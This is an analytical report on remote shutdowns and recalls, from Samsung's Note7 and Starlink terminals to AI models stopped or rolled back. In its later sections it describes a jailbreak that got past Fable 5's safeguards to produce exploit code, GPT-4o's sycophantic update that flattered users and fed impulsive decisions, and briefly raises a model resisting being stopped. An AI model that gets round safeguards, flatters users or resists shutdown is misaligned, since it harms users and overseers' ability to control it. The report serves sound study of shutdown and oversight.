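Samsung used software to limit or disable the phones that people had kept. TechRadar reported that Samsung had already restricted the US phones once. The final US update, due to start on 19 December and finish within 30 days, would stop the phones from charging and from working as mobile devices. In Britain, Samsung only capped charging at 30% from 15 December, according to MacRumors' *Samsung to Cap Note7 Battery Charging at 30% in UK* (2016). In Canada, it cut the phones off from mobile networks.

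The US update had to go through the mobile carriers, and Verizon, the largest, refused to send it. Neowin's *Verizon won't release update to break Galaxy Note7 devices in the US* quotes the company's explanation that customers might need to reach family, doctors or emergency services during the holidays. Six days later, Verizon (2016) announced that it would send the update, but not until 5 January 2017. In the meantime, it urged customers to stop using the phone. Fortune (2016) noted that the company did not explain the change.

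Verizon was not unusually slow, though it got the attention. MacRumors (2016) lists the other carriers' dates as 27 December for T-Mobile, 5 January for AT&T and 8 January for Sprint, so three of the four big carriers left the phones working over the holidays.

Verizon's reason was serious, because an owner with no other phone could not have called an ambulance. But leaving the phones working risked a fire. The British cap was a sensible compromise, since a phone at 30% charge can still make an emergency call and its battery stores less energy.

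The number of phones the update disabled is unclear. The 93% figure dates from before the update, and some of the remaining owners were determined to keep their phones, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung to kill surviving Note 7s with software update*. A phone that never connected would also have missed the update, though few people want to keep a phone offline.

An AI developer can face the same difficulty if customers reach its model through a cloud company. Their contract should specify how fast the cloud company must act, so that they settle any disagreement before an emergency.

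### Adobe Flash and the Dalian railway depot

Adobe's Flash Player ran animations, games and forms in web pages. Attackers often exploited its security holes. In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would end support on 31 December 2020, and from 12 January 2021 the player blocked Flash content. Gadgets 360 reported that Adobe had also built the cut-off into earlier releases, so users could not avoid it by skipping the last update.

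Each copy already contained the cutoff date, so Adobe did not need to send a command on the day. A built-in date works even on a computer with no connection, which no letter or update can do. But the maker has to choose the date before release, when it doesn't yet know of any particular danger. It could instead issue a licence that lapses every month unless the maker renews it, and then stop every unit within a month by not renewing. If the renewal system broke down, though, every unit would stop when its licence ran out, including those in hospitals.

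Staff at a railway depot in Dalian, in north-eastern China, lost access to the local dispatch system on the morning of 12 January. By 8:16 they had traced the problem to Flash, which Adobe had disabled, according to the depot's minute-by-minute account, translated by TechNode (2021). They spent the day restoring an older version from a backup and had mostly succeeded by 10 pm, but automatic updates then disabled Flash again. According to HotHardware's *Adobe Finally Kills Flash*, they permanently fixed one station shortly after 1 am and had all of them working by about 4:30, roughly 20 hours after tracing the problem to Flash.

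Apple Daily's *As Adobe Flash stops running, so do some railroads in China* (2021) reported a complete shutdown of the city's railways. The depot later said that the problem had affected only its newer computers and no trains. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but its version is more likely to be true. In its original account, the depot admitted even that a printer would not work, and TechNode's retelling of that account mentions no stopped trains.

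The depot had received three and a half years' notice. It seems to have kept using Flash because its dispatch system needed it. It could restore Flash because it still had an old copy, and people who have downloaded AI models will also still have their copies.

Adobe allowed some copies of Flash to keep running. Its page for business customers explained that administrators could still allow Flash on websites they listed, at their own risk, and that another company, HARMAN, would sell continued support. The makers of the main web browsers were also disabling Flash, on a timetable that Adobe had coordinated with some of them. Anyone who wanted to keep using Flash on the open web therefore had to get past two blocks, one in Flash and one in the browser. Two blocks made by different companies are harder to get past than one, because using an old copy of Flash does not remove the browser's block.

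### Stolen harvesters

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely. This account comes from a CNN report that relies on one unnamed contact and that CTV News carried as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. DW provides some support, reporting that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machines were among those stolen, also said they were locked.

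Accounts differ on who sent the command to lock the machines. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, says the dealer, Agrotek, did, while The Drive notes that the reports do not identify the sender. It is also unclear how many of the 27 machines the command reached, since CNN's contact described only the harvesters as locked.

This was the easiest kind of remote stop to justify, because the rightful owner wanted it, but it may not have lasted. The contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to work on the locks, and they could still sell the machines for parts. Someone who has a machine can work on it for months, while the dealer can do little more than track its location.

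### Solar inverters that failed a check

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. On 15 November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working, according to *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the technology blog BornCity. Their screens showed a message that owners could not use the device in their country.

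Deye denied controlling the devices remotely. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and display the message automatically if the check fails. It added that the affected models lacked US safety certification and that its contracts forbade distributors to sell them there. BornCity also points to a commercial motive, because Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States and had gone to court over sales by others.

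Both reasons may be true. Whether a command or a failed check had cut their power mattered little to the owners. Deye had designed the check and presumably also controlled the list of authorised devices.

Deye said the shutdown affected "a few" inverters, all in the United States, but BornCity also collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica. In a comment on the blog, a German with a house in Costa Rica described 16 days without power or running water before Deye supplied an unlocking code. Nobody seems to have verified this account, but disabling devices based on faulty location records could plausibly cause such an outage. Sol-Ark offered affected households a replacement at a reduced price, so an owner whose inverter had been working would have had to pay for another.

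BornCity understood from Sol-Ark's statement that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, Deye's check disabled inverters that received a refusal but not those that received no reply. Disabling inverters that received no reply would have stopped the offline units too, but it would also have shut down the inverter of every customer whose internet connection failed. Baidu's robotaxis probably stopped in Wuhan in a similar way, when they lost contact with the company's computers. A designer has to risk either missing offline devices or stopping devices that should keep running, and Deye's choice was the safer one for home electricity.

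### Starlink's list of permitted terminals

Starlink is the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and its terminals are useless without SpaceX's satellites. The Ukrainian army has hundreds of thousands of terminals. They have never been officially sold in Russia, but reports from 2024 described Russian troops using terminals imported through other countries and registered to front men, according to *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026). Russian forces later attached terminals to attack drones.

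SpaceX could not cut off Russian units by switching off a region, because Russian and Ukrainian units were using the same kind of terminal along the same front. Post and Farrell of the Kyiv Independent explain that Starlink was already blocked inside Russia but still worked in much of the occupied territory, partly because Ukraine wanted it to.

In early February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX began allowing only terminals on a Ukrainian list, instead of looking for Russian ones. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) reported the cabinet's decision on 2 February. The first list contained terminals whose users had applied by the end of 3 February, and within about two days the defence ministry announced that Russian terminals were blocked. SpaceX also began cutting off any terminal that moved faster than 90 km/h, which works against drones without a list. People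 had known about the problem for roughly two years before the shutdown, which took days to carry out.

A list of permitted users is very effective but also very disruptive, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 200,000 friendly terminals and 5,000 hostile ones. If investigators identify and block 80% of the hostile terminals, 1,000 hostile ones keep working and no friendly user is affected. If the operator instead blocks every unregistered terminal, and only 98% of friendly users have registered, all 5,000 hostile terminals stop working, but so do 4,000 friendly ones.

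Starlink users in Ukraine had this problem. *How to complete Starlink verification*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, listed a wait of up to 48 hours after applying but included no way to check whether a terminal was on the list. Civilians had to apply in person at offices that were short of electricity because of Russian attacks, and queues formed early in the morning. Companies could not yet register online.

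Russia could get around the block through false registration. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, detained people for registering terminals on Russia's behalf, including one who had used his own name and those of relatives in return for money. It then had those terminals blocked. No count of the Russian terminals that were blocked or still worked has been published, so the share blocked is unknown, although the ministry wrote as if it were all of them.

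The military effect is disputed. A source in Ukraine's General Staff, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), described fewer Russian attacks in some areas, but that source had an interest in calling the operation a success. Kolomychenko, writing about two weeks later, expected slower communications and trouble with drone video but no collapse, because Russian units also had radios and fibre-optic cables. Even a shutdown that reaches every device may not end the activity it targets if users have alternatives, and people who lose access to one AI model can often switch to another.

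Starlink is the closest of these cases to a hosted AI model. The model's provider could likewise list the hospitals and emergency services that should keep access when it cuts off everyone else. The queues in Ukraine are a good reason to draw up that list before an emergency.

### The danger of the switch itself

A switch that can stop every unit can also be stolen or misused. Its holder may use it for profit, a government may force the holder to use it, or an outsider may break in and take control of it.

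In 2022, several of the 11 Impuls trains run by Lower Silesian Railways in Poland would not start. The railway had chosen an independent workshop, SPS, over the manufacturer, Newag, to maintain them. SPS hired three members of the hacker group Dragon Sector, who got the trains running after analysing the software for two months, according to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*.

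Dragon Sector said it had found undocumented code that locked the trains. Newag denies disabling them, and demanded that the railway take the repaired trains out of service, saying that hackers had altered them. 404 Media judged that ample evidence contradicted Newag's denial and that the company could not support its safety warning. Newag sued the workshop and the hackers for €1.37 million, alleging defamation and copyright infringement, and Poland's competition authority and prosecutors took up the case, as Krechetov and Savenkova reported.

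If Dragon Sector is right, the lock was a way to punish a customer for using another repairer. The case also shows that such a lock is hard to recognise. The trains appeared to have unexplained faults, and without two months of expert work the railway might have concluded that SPS was bad at repairs.

The Oslo transport operator Ruter tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reported in 2025 that Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection, so the company could in theory stop the bus. About 850 Yutong buses run in Norway, according to EVMagz.

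Yutong called this "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reported that the company told a German newspaper that the communications unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or brakes, and that Yutong sends updates only with the operator's approval. Ruter and Yutong contradict each other about the power supply. Ruter's finding deserves more weight because it examined a bus and had no obvious reason to find fault with vehicles it had just bought. But Ruter did not report stopping the bus remotely.

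VDL could not do the same to its bus, because that model has no over-the-air updates. VDL also couldn't fix a software fault remotely, so every bus would need a workshop visit, as in an ordinary car recall. The risk extends to buses made outside China. Sustainable Bus notes that a new Mercedes model also has over-the-air updates.

Solar inverters are a bigger worry, because switching off many at once could bring down the electricity grid. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral in May 2025 cites experts who say that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. Chinese-made inverters there are linked to more than 200 gigawatts, according to a manufacturers' association. On these figures, an attacker would need to control less than 2% of that capacity, whereas someone using a remote switch to prevent a catastrophe would need to reach a much larger share of the units.

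Weak security can give outsiders that much control. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* describes flaws, since fixed, in the platforms Deye and Solarman run for managing solar plants. Those plants produced about a fifth of the world's solar power.

In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), barred new foreign-made inverter models from the market, acting on a government finding that remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". In August it narrowed the ban to inverters that work with the grid and can have a remote connection. The ban does not affect inverters already in use, or further sales of models the FCC had already authorised, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *U.S. FCC Bans Import of Foreign-Made Power Inverters* (2026). In the EU's terms this resembles a withdrawal, not a recall, and the remote connections that worried the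 government are still in place.

### Sharing control of the switch

One way engineers can make a switch harder to misuse is to authenticate its commands. The sender attaches a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the device ignores any command without a valid one. This stops an attacker who has broken into a management platform from using the switch, provided the key is stored somewhere else. It does not protect against a key holder who misuses the switch.

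The other is to divide the authority so that no single key is enough. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being in a thief's hands, and each key holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable or refusing when a stop is necessary. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Signatures required | Thief can send a stop | Necessary stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 key, 1 holder | 1% | 5% |
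| Both of 2 keys | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any 2 of 3 keys | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Any 1 of 3 keys | 3% | 0.01% |

Requiring both of two keys to stop a system makes misuse much less likely than with a single key, but nearly doubles the chance that a necessary stop fails. Requiring any two of three keys improves on a single key in both respects, because no one holder can force a stop alone or prevent one by refusing or losing a key. The three holders might be the manufacturer, a regulator and the operator. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real holders are not fully independent, and one government could put pressure on all three.

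Some of the cases already involved divided authority. SpaceX could cut off a terminal, but Ukraine decided which ones belonged on the list. Ruter is putting its own controls between Yutong and the buses so that it can delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they arrive. That is fairly easy because the bus has only one outside connection. It would be much harder with the inverters in the Reuters report. Two unnamed people said that some of them contained communication devices missing from the product documents. Such a device could bypass the operator's firewall.

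Ruter's protection also lets it hold back a message that Yutong urgently needs to send, just as Verizon held back Samsung's. Requiring someone's consent gives them the power to block a message, and how many people should have that power depends on whether a wrongful stop or a delay would be worse. Wrongly stopping a city's buses could be worse than fixing a minor fault a day late, but delay is the greater danger when an AI model is helping someone to build a weapon.

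Limiting what the command can do makes this choice easier. SpaceX can reconnect a terminal that it cut off by mistake, and a phone limited to a 30% charge still works. A company could let one key holder order a pause that ends after a day, and require two for anything permanent. A thief with one key could then pause the system for a day but not shut it down permanently, and the other key holders would have that day to decide whether the danger was real.

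## Hosted AI models switched off or rolled back by their makers

A company that hosts its own AI model can switch it off without any action by users. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about four and a half hours after receiving a US government order. This was the first known case of a government order removing a leading AI model from public use. In April 2025, OpenAI took about four days to replace an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and most of that time passed before the rollback began.

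Both stops seem to have reached every user. It is much less certain that the order against Fable 5 made anyone safer, because weaker models that stayed online could reproduce the results that alarmed officials.

### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to defend against such attacks.

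Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a seller of access to its models, told Anthropic about the problem.

The government heard about Amazon's report on Thursday, 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing people familiar with Amazon, says that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they asked him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials to share the report. At least five other companies also called officials that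 evening or the next morning.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The models were still running when the deadline passed at about 2:30 pm. Almost three hours later, the legal order arrived in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which threatened criminal and civil penalties.

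### When access ended on each route

Customers could use Fable 5 through Anthropic's services, the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and other companies' products. Public notices and news reports give times for some of these routes.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Phone call setting the 90-minute deadline, according to the Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives |
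| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5, according to Axios |

IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the 8:50 pm notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces the one from 9:26 pm. Both sites copy companies' service announcements. The times show when each company posted its notice, and the last customer could have lost access before or after that. Amazon wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", but this doesn't confirm that Amazon had finished doing so.

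GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot, its programming assistant, on the same date but gave no hour. There seems to be no public record of when Google's and Microsoft's clouds stopped offering the model. On the routes with known times, the shutdown took between three and a half and five hours from the letter, and it probably took about as long on the others.

Technical work probably took little of that time. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other staff were still arguing with officials after learning that export rules were coming. The company also had to work out what the letter required. Once it had decided, the switch-off itself may have taken minutes, although Anthropic has not published how long it took.

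Amazon posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, whereas Verizon held back Samsung's update for weeks. But Amazon had raised the alarm itself and had no obvious reason to resist, so the case is poor evidence of what a reluctant cloud company would do.

Switching off a model at the source also saves a lot of work. GitHub offered Fable 5 in ten places, including its website, its phone app and several code editors. All of them sent requests to the same hosted model, so none had to be updated to stop it. Many businesses had probably built the model into their own tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, advised them to look for hidden uses of this kind, including software that automatically switches to the newest model. Those tools could fail or change behaviour without warning when the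 model was switched off, but they could not keep it running.

Anthropic left its other models on. Shortly after 10 pm, IsDown (2026) logged elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8, which many customers would have switched to. Displaced users may have overloaded it, but IsDown logged similar errors on several other days that week, so the timing could be a coincidence.

### How an export licence became a worldwide stop

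Lutnick's letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a government licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located. It did not tell the company to cut off Americans. The export rules use "foreign person" for people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and for foreign organisations.

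The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A chipmaker can comply by cancelling those customers' orders, whereas Anthropic had to exclude nearly everyone who wasn't American.

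Anthropic also had to exclude foreigners inside the United States, because of a rule on *deemed exports*. Under this rule, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to Canada. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a French citizen studying in Boston can't be identified by internet address. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, but anyone could have lied, and the company might have been penalized for accepting false answers. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody.

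The stop therefore covered many more people than the order named. In *They screwed us* (2026), Axios quotes a White House official as saying that the government "never wanted this to happen". But officials had demanded that afternoon that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models, so they may also have used the licence rule to compel what they had failed to get by phone.

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. It relied partly on a 2018 power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used, according to an expert quoted by the Miami Herald. The main difficulty is that users of a hosted model send prompts and get answers but never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to describe as a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires. The department had earlier treated cloud computing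 as a service outside the rules and had said that potential access alone is not a release.

The government would probably respond that people with access to a model can slowly take its technology through *distillation*, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training a rival model on the replies. But the rules on deemed exports exclude software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not be enough to make access a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority plausible, though he considered the facts unclear.

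These doubts did not delay the stop, because Anthropic obeyed the order before disputing it. A developer willing to risk the penalties could have kept its model running while it asked a court to block the order. The government had also moved quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Skipping the review saved time, but a reviewer might have asked how Anthropic was supposed to distinguish foreigners from Americans.

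### Whether the danger justified the order

Officials said they had acted because Anthropic would not. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

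Both versions could be largely true, because Anthropic could have offered to work on the jailbreak while refusing to switch off its model in the meantime. It did not switch the model off when officials first asked. Accounts also differ on what the government had agreed to earlier. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5, but a source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had given notice of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

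The public evidence about the danger mostly supports Anthropic. When the company tested other models on the problems in Amazon's report, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least powerful models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

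The letter gave no details of the threat, and officials described it only in general terms. Reporters therefore could not tell at first which flaw had led to the order. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* linked the order to a different jailbreak, which a well-known specialist had posted on X on 10 June. Later accounts from Anthropic, Axios and Fortune all point to Amazon's.

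There is still a reasonable case for a short stop, because by Friday afternoon nobody could be sure how much the jailbreak could unlock. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. A small breach on the third day could have been the first sign of a large one. The FAA used similar reasoning when it grounded the 737 MAX 9 before it knew why the panel had come off.

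In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official also argued that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. This argument depends less on Amazon's findings, because any later jailbreak could also have exposed the underlying model's abilities. But it should also have applied before the launch, when Anthropic was telling the government what it planned to release.

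These arguments support a stop of a few days for testing better than one of nearly three weeks. A narrower restriction might also have been enough. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request about computer security to Opus 4.8 while it investigated, much as Waymo took its cars off freeways but kept them running in cities. But this would have relied on Anthropic's filters to recognise such requests, and the jailbreak had just shown that they could miss some.

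Distrust may also have made a broad stop look safer to officials than a narrower restriction run by Anthropic itself, as it did to California's regulator in the Cruise case. Officials had already quarrelled with Anthropic over who could use an earlier Mythos model. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic cut that company off when asked.

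### Other models could do the same work

If Anthropic's tests are right, someone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could still have got it from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 on Saturday morning, even though Fable 5 had been completely switched off. *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) quotes Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, as saying "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

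When an AI model is dangerous because of what it can help people do, the next-best model may be dangerous in the same way. Cars and aircraft rarely raise this problem. An airline that grounds an A320 because of a fault may replace it with an aircraft that doesn't have the fault.

The effect of stopping a model depends on how much less capable its best substitute is. Suppose 1,000 attackers would use a model and 10% would succeed, making 100 successful attacks. If they all switch to another model and 9% succeed, stopping the first model prevents only 10 of those successful attacks. If only 1% succeed with the substitute, it prevents 90.

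The gap was apparently close to zero for the tasks in Amazon's report, but much larger for the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An administration official likewise told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the level of Mythos. A jailbreak that unlocked all of the underlying model's abilities would therefore have been a good reason for a shutdown, even with GPT-5.5 still available, but Amazon's jailbreak seems to have unlocked very little.

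The order against Mythos 5 is harder to defend on these grounds. Its users were organisations that Anthropic had chosen for defensive work, so the shutdown took nothing away from attackers who had never had access. CEPA, a think tank, argues that it hurt defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. The government may have included the model because of the dispute over the telecoms company, but in that case it had already got what it wanted by asking.

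Other developers also tend to catch up, even when the gap is large. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls. The Commerce Department has no power over Kimi comparable to its power over American developers, but the government can treat American developers alike, and it seems to have moved in that direction. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

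Substitutes can make stopping a model less useful, but they also limit the disruption. Customers who lost Fable 5 could keep working with Opus 4.8 that evening, so the stop caused far less disruption than the failures at hospitals after CrowdStrike's update.

### A return in stages

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also allowed access for those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

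The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense because officials could name everyone who would have it. As with the register of Starlink terminals in Ukraine, an easy check against a list replaced a difficult check on each user, in this case of nationality.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. It was the same model with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 had got worse.

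That 99% applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist new ones. Anthropic says government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, the new classifier was a small improvement for an 18-day suspension.

Anthropic promised to restore access through partner clouds "as quickly as possible", and access through Amazon returned within hours. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) got an answer from the model at 3:50 pm Tokyo time on 1 July (2:50 am in New York). Only one of the routes it tried through Amazon's cloud worked. Another returned errors, and a third could not find the model, though the tester had never tried the third route before the suspension. GitHub announced Fable 5's return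 to Copilot the same day, in a post copied by TraeAI (2026). Google's and Microsoft's clouds followed soon after, but the exact dates are unclear.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's case involved a much milder danger and no government. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

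OpenAI could have caught the fault before release. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and did not measure sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, which was weak evidence because people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI released the update because of their reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI took about two days after release to detect the problem, by watching early reactions over the weekend. That Sunday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly admitted that the model had become too sycophantic. Late that night, engineers changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. This was a stopgap, like Waymo's restrictions, but by OpenAI's account it quickly reduced much of the harm.

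On Monday OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version. On Tuesday Altman announced that free users were back on it and that paying users would follow. The rollback took about 24 hours, several times longer than switching off Fable 5. OpenAI said it had moved carefully to keep the service stable. A rollback also presumably needs enough computers loaded with the old version before users can move across, whereas a shutdown needs no replacement. If a fault were immediately dangerous, it would be better to switch the model off first and restore the old version afterwards.

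The rollback may not have removed the whole problem, because Altman had blamed "the last couple of" updates and OpenAI reverted only the latest one. It also could not undo advice that people had already followed. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a four-day fault could affect a very large number of conversations.

OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the numbers look good. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The model therefore had no public users to cut off.

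### Why these models were easy to stop

Anthropic obeyed an order it considered wrong, and OpenAI wanted to remove its own faulty update. Neither case shows what happens when a developer hides a problem, as Cruise did, or keeps its model running during a court case, or when a model resists being stopped.

Fable 5 also ran only on computers operated by Anthropic or a few large American partners, and customers never had the weights.

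Anthropic could restore the model easily because it had kept the weights, but keeping them also preserved the danger. Someone who stole the weights during those 18 days could have run the model without any of Fable 5's classifiers, and the order would not have prevented it.

Fable 5 was also only three days old. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure probably includes everyone who could have chosen it, whether or not they did. GitHub was still introducing it gradually, and business customers had to turn it on themselves. Few organisations can have rebuilt their work around the model in three days, and those that had could return to their previous one. By contrast, the Pentagon's staff had worked with Claude for much longer when they were told to stop using it, and some ChatGPT users had grown deeply attached to GPT-4o by the time OpenAI retired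 it.

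## Removing an AI model that people depend on

An established model is harder to remove than Fable 5 was after three days, because people have built their work or habits around it. The US military took about seven months to stop using Claude after President Trump ordered it to. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days because users protested, and retired it permanently only in February 2026.

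### The order to remove Claude

Claude was the first AI model the Pentagon approved for its classified networks, where the defence software company Palantir hosted it. Anthropic's contract terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

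About an hour before the deadline, Trump announced that the federal government would stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, "effective immediately", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The military, which depended on Claude more than any other part of the government, got the most time to phase it out, six months.

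Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 180 days ended on 2 September.

The United States was at war with Iran by then, and its forces were using Claude. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was a priority that they not lose important tools during major combat operations (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to another model (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). The department was relying in combat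 on a product it had just declared a risk to national security, presumably because it thought losing Claude overnight would be worse than keeping it for a few months.

### Minutes to swap, months to replace

A source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that a swap would take minutes and retraining people much longer. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

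Both can be right, because loading a new model is only a small part of replacing the old one. The military uses Palantir's Maven system to analyse intelligence and choose targets, and the system contained prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Instructions tuned to one model may work badly with another, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. Other staff would also lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

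Certification adds to the delay, because any replacement has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

Reviewing the tools built on a model can take far longer than replacing the model. Suppose a department has 200 tools built on one model, and each needs two days of a reviewer's time. Five reviewers would need 80 working days, or about four months, even if loading the new model took ten minutes.

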